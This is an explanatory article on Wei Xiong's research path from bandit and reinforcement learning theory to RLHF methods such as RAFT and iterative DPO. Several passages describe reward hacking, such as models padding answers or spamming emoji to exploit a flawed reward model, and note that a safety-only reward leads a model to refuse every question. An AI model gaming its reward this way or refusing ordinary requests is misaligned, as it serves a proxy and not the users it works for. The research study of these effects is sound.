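# Wei Xiong's path from reinforcement learning theory to language model alignment

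## Who is Wei Xiong, and how was he trained?

Wei Xiong is a machine learning researcher who works on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the practice of training a language model on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. He came to RLHF from mathematics, having proved theorems as a student in China and Hong Kong about algorithms that learn by trial and error which options give the most reward. From 2023 he applied that kind of theory to language models. He co-authored RAFT, a method that trains a model to imitate the best of its own responses, and an early mathematical treatment of RLHF as a decision problem. On his homepage, Xiong describes the algorithms from this work as "crucial components" of the alignment frameworks behind LLaMA and Qwen, the open model families of Meta and Alibaba. By June 2026, the *Current Students* page of his former adviser, Tong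 Zhang, listed him among past members of the group, as a research scientist at OpenAI.

He shares his name with many other academics. The computer science bibliography dblp uses numbers to distinguish him from fifteen of them, and lists him as *Wei Xiong 0015*. He is most easily confused with the Princeton finance professor Wei Xiong, who also has a first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), in physics, and is a fellow of the HKUST Institute for Financial Research in Hong Kong.

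### Education and advisers

Xiong received his bachelor's degree in mathematics from USTC, in Hefei, in June 2021. He also studied electronic engineering, and in a CV from spring 2024 he lists his rank as first of 72 students in statistics and second of 352 in electronic engineering. The teacher he worked with most closely was Cong Shen, who works on machine learning and wireless communications. Shen had been a professor at USTC before moving to the University of Virginia, where Xiong was his research assistant from August to November 2019.

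From June to October 2020, Xiong did his first internship with Tong Zhang, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). It led to an optimization paper, *PMGT-VR* (Ye, Xiong and Zhang, 2020), about fitting one model across a network of computers that each hold part of a dataset and can exchange information only with their neighbours. At each step, every computer averages its estimate with its neighbours' estimates several times. It also keeps a running guess at the direction in which the whole network should move. Ye, Xiong and Zhang proved that the network converges about as fast as a comparable method with one central coordinator.

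Xiong interned at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing from January 2021 until May, according to the HKUST mathematics department's page, or June, according to his homepage. He used reinforcement learning to estimate how much data a connection can carry during real-time communication. He also co-wrote a paper on rewards with several dimensions, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference that year.

He then entered HKUST on the Hong Kong PhD Fellowship, a government scheme with 300 awards for 2021–22, according to the Turkish higher education council YÖK. The scheme was open only to people seeking admission as new full-time doctoral students, according to Far Eastern Federal University's *HK Phd Scheme 2021*, so he almost certainly enrolled for a doctorate. But he left with a Master of Philosophy in mathematics, dated August 2023 on his CV, with Zhang as adviser and a thesis on reinforcement learning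 theory. The HKUST department page still lists him as a "PhD Student", but the newest of his papers listed there is from 2023, so the CV is the better source for the degree he left with.

In August 2023 he began a doctorate in computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), under Zhang and Nan Jiang. Zhang had not yet arrived. Adams (2023) wrote in *Computer Science welcomes 17 new faculty members*, a university announcement of 27 September, that Zhang would join from HKUST in December.

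Zhang works on machine learning theory, statistics and optimization, and more recently on the training of language models. He has moved between universities and companies for much of his career, with posts at IBM, Yahoo, Google, Baidu and Tencent. Jiang, who has taught at UIUC since 2018, does narrower and more theoretical work. He describes his subject on his own page as the theoretical foundation of reinforcement learning, especially with function approximation. Function approximation is used when a problem has too many situations to list in a table, so the learner has to generalize from the ones it has met to new ones.

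A copy of Xiong's homepage saved in June 2026 still described him as a first-year doctoral student, almost three years after he had started. Zhang's group page lists his later position at OpenAI but doesn't indicate whether he completed the doctorate.

### The basic concepts

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. It could give a short correct answer, a vague one, or a long one padded with compliments. The chatbot's *policy* is the probability it assigns to each possible response to that prompt. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the policy so that responses with a high numerical reward become more likely.

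If the chatbot gives one answer and receives a score for that answer alone, it faces a *bandit problem*. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and researchers call the options "arms". Because the chatbot never sees how the other answers would have scored, it has to divide its attempts between answers that have scored well and answers it has hardly tried. The problem is "contextual" when each choice comes with information, here the user's question.

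Theorists measure a learner's performance by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. If the best answer has an average reward of 0.9 and the chatbot ten times gives one that averages 0.5, its regret is 4. Some regret is unavoidable, because a learner cannot rule out a bad option without trying it. In the standard bandit problem, the lowest possible regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles it.

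People find it easier to pick the better of two chatbot answers than to grade one consistently on a scale, so developers collect comparisons and train a *reward model* to assign scores that fit them. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, about 73% of people should prefer A. RLHF then trains the policy to score well on the reward model, which replaces the human judges. Lambert's introductory textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), traces RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

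A reward model is only an approximation of what people want. If the people who compared answers slightly favoured long ones, the chatbot may discover that padding earns points and pad everything. This is *reward hacking*: raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A common defence is the *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the response probabilities away from those of the starting model. Training then maximizes

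expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the responses the new policy gives, and β sets the price. Say the padded answer had a probability of 1% at the start and training pushes it to 90%, with the other answers shrinking in proportion. The divergence is then about 3.8, and with β at 0.1 the charge is 0.38 points. Padding that gains only 0.2 points in average reward is no longer worth the change. An early outline of the RLHF Book, as Lambert's text is also known, places this penalty among the safeguards against over-optimization. Xiong's later papers treat RLHF as a contextual bandit problem with exactly such a charge.

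### Bandits with several players

As an undergraduate, he studied bandit problems in which several learners play at once, a model of radios that must share a limited set of channels without a central controller. In every round, each of M players picks one of K arms, where K is at least M. A player who is alone on an arm receives a random reward between 0 and 1. If two or more players pick the same arm, they collide and get no reward. The players can't send each other messages, but they need to learn how rewarding each arm is and spread themselves over the good ones.

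In 2019 Etienne Boursier and Vianney Perchet found that such players can share their estimates by using collisions as a code. A player sends a 1 by deliberately choosing another's arm and a 0 by staying away from it, though the players lose some rewards while signalling. For years researchers had assumed that the players could not pool what they learn, and so must do worse than a central controller by a factor of M.

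The trick works only if players can recognize a collision. Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2020) took on a harder case in *Decentralized Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with No Collision Information*, Xiong's first paper, which he signed from the University of Virginia. In this case a player sees only the reward, so a zero may mean a collision or just bad luck. They noticed that this matches the "Z-channel" in information theory, where a 1 always gets through but a 0 sometimes arrives as a 1. Error-correcting codes can reduce such errors, and the simplest code repeats each bit. If an arm gives no reward half the time, a single 0 is misread half the time, but the chance that ten repeats of a 0 all give zero reward is about one in a thousand. Their algorithm, EC-SIC, combines such codes with short messages of fixed length and a "leader" who collects everyone's estimates and decides which arms to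 keep.

Shi and colleagues described the resulting regret as approaching that of a central controller. It grows with the logarithm of time, but communication adds regret that rises with the square of the number of players, and the players must know in advance a lower limit on the arms' average rewards and the gap between good and bad arms. A year later, *A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits* (2021) still treated it as an open question whether players without collision information can match a central controller.

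The follow-up, *Heterogeneous Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2021), addressed a different version of the problem. Players can see collisions again, but the same arm may be worth more to one player than to another, as a radio channel may be clear in one place and noisy in the next. The players therefore have to find the best assignment of arms to players, not just the M best arms. Six players can choose among eight arms in 262,144 ways, counting choices that collide. The paper proposed an algorithm called BEACON, short for Batched Exploration with Adaptive COmmunicatioN. Chengshuai Shi was the first author and Xiong the second. Xiong had written his USTC thesis on multi-player bandits, and by the time the paper appeared at NeurIPS he was at HKUST.

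BEACON starts with a short routine in which the players work out how many they are and take numbers. Player 1 becomes the leader. The game then runs in epochs:

1. The players send the leader updated estimates of their arms, but only for an arm whose number of trials has roughly doubled since the last report.
2. The leader adds a bonus to each estimate, larger for arms with few trials. This gives an "upper confidence bound", an optimistic guess at what the arm may be worth.
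3. A standard matching procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the assignment with the highest total of these optimistic values without going through all the possibilities.
4. The leader signals each player's arm to that player, and everyone stays put for a batch of rounds. The batch is about as long as the past trials of the least-tried arm in the assignment. The leader ends it with a collision.

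The optimism in step 2 makes the players try options they know little about. They get high rewards if the optimistic guess is right; otherwise the bonus shrinks and they move on. The RL theory that Xiong went on to study at HKUST uses the same principle.

Communication was still a problem, because an estimate needs more binary digits as it becomes more precise, so messages would grow longer as the game went on. In BEACON, a player sends only the difference from the last report, which is small because successive estimates of the same average lie close together. The player also drops the leading zeros, sending, for example, 110 instead of 000110. Shi and colleagues proved that about eight bits are enough on average, however long the game lasts, and in their simulations they often saw messages with only one or two non-zero bits.

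Their main theorem bounds BEACON's regret after T rounds at the order of M²K log(T)/Δ, where Δ is the gap in total reward between the best and second-best collision-free assignments. The best earlier guarantee, for an algorithm called METC, had M³ instead of M², a tenfold difference for ten players, ignoring constants. More importantly, BEACON's bound matches, up to factors logarithmic in K, a known lower limit for a central controller with full information, so having no explicit means of communication barely affects how the players' regret grows. That lower limit applies when rewards on different arms may be correlated, and a controller can do better when the arms are independent.

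Shi and colleagues tested BEACON only in simulation. On a difficult game with five players and five arms, taken from the METC paper, its regret was about a seventh of METC's. Over 100 randomly generated games of the same size, each a million rounds long, its regret was about a sixth of METC's on average. A centralized algorithm did slightly better than BEACON in some tests, and the two regret curves were sometimes too close to tell apart. All these games had independent rewards, so the tests show a large practical gain over METC but don't cover the correlated case on which the lower limit depends.

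The paper also covers goals other than the sum of the rewards, such as maximizing the reward of the worst-off player. Regret still grows with the logarithm of time for these goals, provided that the matching problem in step 3 can be solved, which is computationally very hard for some of them. Shi and colleagues conceded that solving it could be too much for small networked devices when there are many players and arms. BEACON also needs players to cooperate, and they left selfish players to future work.

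## What did he study at HKUST, and what took him to language models?

At HKUST, Xiong moved from bandits to problems in which each action also changes the situation the learner faces next. Theorists model these problems as *Markov decision processes*. An episode has H steps, and in each step the learner sees the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. An action that earns no immediate reward may still be the best choice if it leads to states where the learner can earn more later.

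He worked on offline learning, where the learner has only a fixed dataset, and on online learning, where it gathers data as it goes. Besides Zhang, his main collaborators were Han Zhong, then at Peking University, and Zhuoran Yang of Yale. On his CV, Xiong lists a virtual visit with Yang in spring 2022.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Suppose a company wants to improve its chatbot using only old logs. Answer A appears in them 400 times, with an average reward of 0.7, and answer B appears four times, with an average of 0.9. B's average is less reliable because four lucky scores could easily produce it. A *pessimistic* learner ranks the answers by a lower confidence bound, the estimated value minus a penalty that shrinks with more data. If the penalty is 1/√n for an answer seen n times, A scores 0.65 and B only 0.4, so the learner picks A.

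BEACON does the opposite by adding a bonus for little-tried options. This is safe online because new trials soon correct an estimate that is too high. An offline learner gets no new trials, so if it simply takes the highest average among many options, it will tend to choose one with little data whose results happened to be good.

For problems with many states, theorists often assume that d known features describe each pair of state and action, and that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The penalty is then large where the features point in a direction that the data hardly cover. Ying Jin, Yang and Zhaoran Wang had shown in 2020 that a pessimistic method of this kind falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. So the dataset needs good *coverage* of what the best policy would do, and gaps elsewhere do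 little harm.

But their penalty was larger than necessary. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022) traced part of the excess to how the method works backwards from the last step, using the same data to estimate the value of later states and then to judge earlier actions. This makes the errors depend on one another. The usual remedy is a guarantee that holds for every value function the method might produce, but this increases the penalty by a factor of √d, or tenfold with 100 features. Xiong and colleagues split the estimated value into the true optimal value, which doesn't depend on the data, and a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows, so they needed that guarantee only for the remainder.

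Their method, further refined to give noisier observations less weight, came within logarithmic factors of the best possible performance. But they had to assume that the data cover every feature direction at least a little, which Jin, Yang and Wang had not needed to do.

### Why games need more data

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A single learner needs data only on the best policy, but data on the equilibrium strategies is not enough here. The learner also needs data on what happens when one player deviates, to tell whether that player would gain.

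Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, disproved this with two small games. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff in game 1, then in game 2.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.5 / 0 | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
| **A2** | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / −1 |
| **A3** | 0 / 1 | −1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The equilibrium is A2 against B2 in game 1, and A3 against B3 in game 2. Suppose the dataset contains only those two cells. It covers the equilibrium of either game, but both cells have zero payoff in both games, so no algorithm can use the data to distinguish the games. If the row player chooses A2 in game 2, an opponent who plays B3 wins a point. Choosing A3 in game 1 is just as bad, because the opponent can play B2. Mixing A2 and A3 doesn't help either, because for any pair of strategies, the players' combined gains from deviating are at least 2 across the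 two games, and therefore at least 1 in one of them.

To confirm the equilibrium of game 1, the learner also needs the rest of row A2 and column B2, which show how each side fares when the other deviates. That makes five cells, and the four corners don't matter. Zhong and colleagues generalized this into a measure called *relative uncertainty*, which is how poorly the data cover the worst case in which one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other plays any strategy. In game 1 it equals 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of times the least-tried of the five cells appears in the data. If two players choose at random for 900 rounds, each cell gets about 100 trials and relative uncertainty falls to about 0.1. So a learner can find a good strategy even in data from bad players.

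Their algorithm is pessimistic for each player in turn. It lowers the payoffs of poorly covered cells when it computes the row player's strategy, and raises them for the column player, who wants low payoffs. They proved that low relative uncertainty is sufficient and necessary for learning from a reasonable amount of data, though their upper and lower bounds differ by factors that depend on the number of features and steps. Qiwen Cui and Simon Du found a similar condition at about the same time, for games small enough to list in a table. A few months later, Xiong and colleagues' paper on linear problems closed most of the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

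### Measuring how hard it is to explore

An online learner has to find its own data, and in a large problem it can't try everything. Xiong's master's thesis, *A Sufficient Condition of Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023), gives the example of Go, which has about 10^170 states. By 2022 theorists had proposed many conditions under which a learner can generalize well enough from what it has tried, often with a separate algorithm for each. *GEC* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) introduced a single measure, the *generalized eluder coefficient*, that covers most of these conditions.

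In each episode, the learner picks a hypothesis, either a model of the environment or an estimate of how valuable each action is, and follows the policy that would be best if the hypothesis were true. Its *prediction error* is the reward that the hypothesis promises minus the reward that the policy earns on average. Its *training error* measures how badly the hypothesis fits the data from earlier episodes. The GEC is the smallest number for which, whatever sequence of hypotheses the learner tries,

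total prediction error ≤ √(GEC × total training error),

plus a start-up cost that is usually minor. When the GEC is small, a learner whose hypotheses fit the past can't go on being badly wrong about what comes next. In a linear problem with d features, for instance, such a hypothesis can be far off only in directions that the data have hardly covered. Each surprise fills in one of them, and there are only d, so the GEC is about H × d, up to a logarithmic factor.

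Optimism connects this to regret. If the learner's hypothesis always predicts at least as much reward as the best policy could achieve, the regret can't exceed the total prediction error. If the learner also keeps each hypothesis's training error below β at every step, its regret over T episodes is at most about √(GEC × H × T × β). Since β grows only logarithmically with T, running four times as many episodes roughly doubles the total regret and halves the average per episode. The learner still has to explore, but the mathematical problem is now one of fitting past data, which statisticians understand much better.

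Zhong and colleagues showed that the GEC is low for two broad families of problems, the "bilinear class" and those with low "Bellman eluder dimension", neither of which contains the other. It is also low for several kinds of partially observable problem, in which the learner sees only clues to the state. In general, the number of samples needed to solve partially observable problems can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even with just two hidden states. The kinds with low GEC have extra structure that makes them easier, such as recent observations that reveal the hidden state.

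The guarantees assume *realizability*, meaning that the true model or value function is among the learner's hypotheses. They also require a low GEC, because some problems that satisfy realizability still take exponentially long to learn. Methods that estimate values directly often need *completeness* too, meaning that if the method takes any value function it can represent and computes the values one step earlier, it can also represent the result. Xiong pointed out in his thesis that a richer hypothesis class isn't always safer, because adding functions can destroy completeness.

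The original GEC paper used *posterior sampling*, which draws a hypothesis at random, with better odds for those that fit the data and promise high rewards. In his thesis, Xiong replaced the random draw with an optimization called Maximize to EXplore (MEX). The learner chooses the hypothesis with the highest value of

promised reward − η × training loss,

where η sets how much the fit counts. Say one hypothesis promises 0.6 with a loss of 10, and another promises 0.9 with a loss of 11. With η at 0.1 the scores are −0.4 and −0.2, so the learner tries the more hopeful one. If new data raise the losses to 15 and 20, the scores become −0.9 and −1.1, and it switches back. Earlier optimistic methods first worked out the set of all plausible hypotheses and then searched it for the most hopeful. MEX folds both steps into one objective. Xiong shared first authorship of the conference version, *Maximize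 to Explore*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, with Zhihan Liu and Miao Lu.

He acknowledged that the algorithms in the thesis use data efficiently but are computationally inefficient in general, and that their regret grows faster with episode length than that of the best specialized methods. He also conceded that the decision-estimation coefficient, a rival measure from Dylan Foster and colleagues, may cover problems that the GEC misses. But the GEC applies to classic algorithms that can't be analysed with the rival measure, and it gives better regret bounds in some cases.

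### The turn to language models

Xiong had been working on language models for half a year when he submitted the thesis in July 2023. His CV describes him as a "core founding member" of LMFlow from January 2023, responsible for its RLHF component. LMFlow is an open-source toolkit from Zhang's group for adapting existing language models on modest hardware. It covers four stages (Diao, Pan and colleagues, *LMFlow*, 2023): training a model on text from a field, training it for a task, teaching it to follow instructions, and RLHF.

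They reported that one consumer graphics card could train a medical model "comparable to ChatGPT" in five hours. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.5% on three sets of medical questions, against ChatGPT's 55.2%, but it led only on the two sets that came from the same sources as its training data. On the third, it scored 44.5% and ChatGPT scored 57.0%.

Neither his CV nor the thesis acknowledgements explain why Xiong changed subject, so one can only infer the motive from the papers. The change was abrupt. Of the 13 papers on his HKUST page, only the newest, *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), is about aligning generative models. But *RAFT* also has the clearest link to his earlier work, because it cites his offline RL paper to explain why training a model to imitate a fixed set of good answers tends to fall short. The dataset would have to cover every response the best policy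 might produce, and there are far too many possible responses for that. The paper concludes that the model should generate new data during training.

Hanze Dong, who shared first authorship with Xiong, was also in Zhang's group at HKUST. He later worked at Salesforce and then Microsoft Research.

### How RAFT works

The standard RL algorithm for RLHF at the time was proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples responses and makes each one more or less likely, depending on how its reward compares with the reward predicted by a second model, the "critic". PPO is hard to tune, and it usually keeps four models in memory at once: the model being trained, a frozen copy for the KL penalty, the reward model and the critic.

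RAFT, short for Reward rAnked FineTuning, replaces this with repeated imitation:

1. The current model writes K responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores them, and only the best response to each prompt stays.
3. The model trains on those winners exactly as it would on human-written examples.
4. The improved model starts again with new prompts, until the reward stops rising.

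A larger K gives better winners, but the returns diminish quickly. Dong and colleagues gave an upper limit on the gain that grows with √(log K), so going from 8 responses to 32 raises that limit by only 29%. Repeating the cycle gets around this because each round draws its winners from a better model. RRHF, a method that appeared the same month, also trained on high-reward responses, but took them from a range of sources.

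In the main experiment, Dong and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA-7B and HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless of two responses. They first trained the model on the preferred responses from 112,000 examples. They then trained a separate 3-billion-parameter reward model, which agreed with the human choice about 75% of the time on held-out pairs. From this common starting point they ran RAFT, with 2,048 prompts per round and K at 32, and PPO. These were the results on 4,608 test prompts:

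| Responses | Average reward | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA-7B | −0.435 | 4.781 | 119.9 |
| After imitating preferred responses | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
| RAFT | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |
| Preferred responses in the dataset | 1.873 | – | 154.2 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. RAFT beat PPO on both measures, but the rewards come from the same reward model both methods trained against. The judgements of people and GPT-4 on 100 random prompts are therefore more informative. People who didn't know which model wrote each response preferred RAFT 66 times and PPO 14 times, with 20 ties. When PPO had a weaker KL penalty, they preferred RAFT 44 times and PPO 32 times, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 favoured RAFT by about two to one or more in both comparisons.

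The comparison also wasn't quite even. PPO ran out of memory on the eight graphics cards available, so Dong and colleagues used it to train only a small set of added weights, while RAFT updated the whole model. PPO's memory use is part of the case for RAFT, which can load its models one at a time and works wherever ordinary fine-tuning does. RAFT was also faster, taking about 7 hours against 8.7 for the quickest PPO run.

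Because RAFT generates responses separately from training, a small model can also learn from a larger model's highest-reward responses. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, reached a reward of 0.739 when trained on LLaMA's responses but only 0.210 when trained on its own. Since RAFT uses only the ranking of responses, random noise in the rewards affected it less than it affected PPO.

Another advantage is that people can read the selected responses before the model trains on them. In an early run, the reward model wrongly gave higher scores to responses with emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon began using them throughout its answers. The researchers noticed that the selected responses were becoming less varied and removed the ones with these symbols.

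Inspection doesn't prevent reward hacking, though. To study it, Dong and colleagues trained against two weaker reward models and used the 3-billion-parameter one as a stand-in for true quality. With both RAFT and PPO, quality by this measure rose at first and then fell, even while the weaker model's scores held steady or kept rising. With the weakest reward model, RAFT reached a higher peak than PPO but then dropped sharply. Dong and colleagues recommended stopping early and training better reward models. RAFT also depends heavily on the responses it has to choose from. If all 32 are bad, the model learns to imitate the least bad one.

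## How did he turn theory into a method and an open recipe for RLHF?

RAFT made little use of the exploration theory that Xiong had studied at HKUST. He applied that theory to RLHF in December 2023, four months after moving to UIUC. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analysed the objective that companies were already using for RLHF and derived from it a way to decide which responses people should compare. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2024.

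Xiong shared first authorship with Hanze Dong, by then at Salesforce AI Research, and Chenlu Ye, who, like Xiong, went from USTC to HKUST and then UIUC. Ye and Xiong had already co-written a paper on learning from corrupted data.

### What the best policy looks like

The paper assumes that every response has a true reward and that people choose between responses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The objective is expected reward minus the KL penalty, weighted by the coefficient η.

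Earlier theory of RLHF mostly left out the penalty. The best policy then gives the top-scoring response every time, which Xiong and colleagues considered a poor description of a useful chatbot. A model that maximizes only a "safety" reward, for instance, tends to refuse every question. With the penalty, the best policy is

π(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) × exp(r(x, a)/η),

where π₀(a|x) is the probability that the starting model gives response a to prompt x, and r is the reward. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to one.

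If two responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, the better one ends up with a probability of 73% at η = 1 and 88% at η = 0.5. At η = 0.1, the value in Xiong's experiments, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. The starting model still matters when the penalty is strong. If the better response starts at 1%, it reaches less than 3% at η = 1, but more than 99% at η = 0.1.

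Xiong and colleagues kept π₀ fixed as the reference throughout training. If the reference moved to the newest model after each round, every round would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/η) again. In the first example, the better response would rise from 73% to 88% in the second round, as if η had been halved, and the penalty would gradually weaken.

### Choosing which responses to compare

In practice nobody knows the true reward, so the formula has to use one estimated from comparisons. In undated slides titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: From Theory to Algorithm*, Xiong gives an example of how a fixed dataset can mislead. For a coding prompt, the dataset might compare good code with good code, good with bad, and bad with bad, but for "What is the best fitness app?" it might compare only a useless counter-question with a refusal. A reward model can learn little from that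 last pair about what a good answer looks like.

The gaps are large because responses are long. Two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, give the same response probabilities that differ by an average factor of about e⁸⁰, according to Xiong. A 22% difference on each of 400 words would produce this ratio. Data from one model may therefore contain almost no information about the responses another is likely to give.

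For a fixed dataset, the paper uses pessimism, as in Xiong's earlier offline work. When new feedback is available, it uses two policies with different jobs:

1. Fit a reward to all the comparisons so far. The *main policy* is the best policy for that reward, according to the formula above.
2. Choose a second policy, the *enhancer*, whose responses differ from the main policy's in the ways that past comparisons reveal least about. It may move away from the main policy only as far as the expected information justifies.
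3. For each prompt in a batch, draw one response from each policy and ask a person which is better.
4. Add the answers to the data and repeat.

The enhancer can give mediocre responses because only the main policy has to be good in the end. If the original dataset already covers the best policy well, the starting model can serve as the enhancer.

The main theorems assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, which makes it possible to measure what the comparisons reveal. Suppose two of the features are brevity and politeness, and people have compared 99 pairs of responses that differ by one unit of brevity and nothing else. In the simplest version of the paper's formula, the uncertainty about brevity has fallen from 1 to 0.1 while the uncertainty about politeness is still 1, so the enhancer should now vary politeness.

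Xiong and colleagues proved that, for a reward with d features, about d rounds of d/ε² comparisons each, ignoring constants and logarithms, will with high probability produce at least one main policy within ε of the best. With 10 features and ε = 0.1, that is ten rounds of 1,000 comparisons. Halving the permitted error quadruples the total number of comparisons, and so does doubling the number of features. The theorem doesn't identify which round produced the good policy, so developers need a validation set to find it. The argument also extends to richer classes of reward, with d replaced by a measure of complexity similar to the GEC.

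That bound doesn't use the fact that the KL penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward, so a small error in the estimated reward lowers the penalized objective by only about the square of that error. In 2025 Heyang Zhao, Ye, Xiong and others used this to prove that an optimistic learner's regret on that objective can grow with only the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas standard bounds for contextual bandits grow with the square root. The advantage shrinks as the penalty gets weaker.

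### From the theorem to a training method

A neural network has no short list of known features, so there is no closed-form formula for its uncertainty. Xiong and his co-authors kept the principle that the two responses should differ a lot while staying plausible, and looked for ways to achieve this with little extra computation. One is to sample at different "temperatures", which make a model's choices more or less random. Another is to sample from versions of the model saved at different points in training. A third pairs an ordinary response with the best of n samples. With n = 8, the KL divergence between those two policies is at most about 1.2, so the best-of-n policy stays close to the ordinary one. For pessimism, a common substitute is to train five reward models separately and use the lowest score.

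To compute the main policy, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023. DPO reads the formula for the best policy backwards. If π is the best policy for some reward, that reward must be η × log(π/π₀), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt and cancels when two responses are compared. The language model can therefore act as its own reward model. Training minimizes

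−log σ( η log[π(good)/π₀(good)] − η log[π(bad)/π₀(bad)] ),

where σ turns the difference in reward into a probability by the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the better response and halved that of the worse one. With η at 0.1, the model implies that people prefer the better response only 53% of the time. If people choose it more often than that, DPO keeps pushing the two apart.

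Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. *Iterative DPO* generates new responses with the latest model, collects new judgements on them, and trains again.

Xiong and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, standing in for human judges. Every method got about 77,000 judgements. The offline methods got them all at the start, while the iterative method started with 25,000 and used the other 52,000 on its own new responses over three rounds. The offline methods included RSO, from Tianqi Liu and colleagues, which trains a separate reward model and uses it to select and label new responses before running DPO. The paper's own offline method selects responses in several smaller steps, because a single step may reject almost every candidate. In one example in the paper, going from one step to eleven raises the acceptance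 rate per step from about 0.004% to 40%.

| Method | UltraRM reward | Reward on a different prompt set | GPT-4 score against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.27 | −0.21 | – |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 50 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 53 |
| The paper's offline method | 2.59 | 2.41 | 57 |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 | 65 |

The last column counts wins on 100 prompts, with each tie counted as half a win. A score of 57 could easily be due to chance, but 65 is less likely to be. The rewards are less independent evidence, because UltraRM also supplied the training judgements. Still, the offline method achieved most of the improvement over DPO without using new judgements, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on fresh responses, even when a learned reward model labels them.

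The iterative model's responses also grew from 161 to 263 tokens (words or parts of words) over the three rounds. Xiong and colleagues conceded that the extra length may explain part of the rise in reward, though RSO's responses were even longer, at 275 tokens.

### The open recipe

In May 2024, Dong, Xiong and colleagues released *RLHF Workflow*, a guide with a full set of models, data and code that let others run the method. The work was a collaboration between UIUC and Salesforce AI Research. Xiong says on his homepage that he started and organized RLHFlow, the open-source project that hosts the guide.

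According to the contribution statement in the paper's appendix, Xiong started the project, wrote the first code for iterative DPO, ran most of the reward model experiments and wrote the paper. Dong was the first in the group to show that iterative DPO could achieve leading results, and delivered the released reward model. Bo Pang of Salesforce ran most of the final training and produced the released language model. Haoxiang Wang, then at UIUC, began the code for a model that compares two responses directly, and assembled the prompts.

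Human feedback was too expensive, so the team trained a reward model on ten public datasets with about 850,000 comparisons. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, rather than people, had judged roughly two-thirds of them.

They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3-8B on public instruction data, then used 60,000 prompts in three rounds of 20,000. In each round, the current model generated 16 responses to every prompt, at two temperatures, and the reward model ranked them. The best and worst responses became a pair for DPO. This departs from the theory, where one policy exploits and the other explores, but it makes the responses in each pair differ as much as possible.

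The 2024 results below include two variants of the recipe. AlpacaEval-2 gives the length-corrected percentage of 805 prompts on which a version of GPT-4 prefers the model's response to its own. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from real users. GSM-8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test coding.

| Model | AlpacaEval-2 | Arena-Hard | GSM-8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
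| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 | 65.2 | 62.3 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 | 63.4 | 60.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 | 64.6 | 60.8 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 78.8 | 66.5 | 62.4 |
| Iterative DPO with UltraRM | 20.7 | 24.3 | 78.9 | 63.7 | 60.8 |
| Meta's LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 20.6 | 79.6 | 61.6 | 61.1 |

The main model beat Meta's chat version of LLaMA-3-8B on all five tests except MBPP. It came close to the 70-billion-parameter version's 34.4 on AlpacaEval-2 but was well behind it on Arena-Hard, at 29.1 against 41.1. Both coding scores fell slightly after supervised fine-tuning. The HumanEval score went from 65.2 to 64.6, a difference of one problem out of 164.

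The jump from 22.5 to 31.3 can't be credited to iteration alone. The team trained the offline baseline for one pass on the Nectar dataset, while the iterative model used different prompts, labels from the new reward model and two passes in each round. The earlier experiment, with 77,000 judgements for every method, is a fairer test of iteration, and it showed smaller gains.

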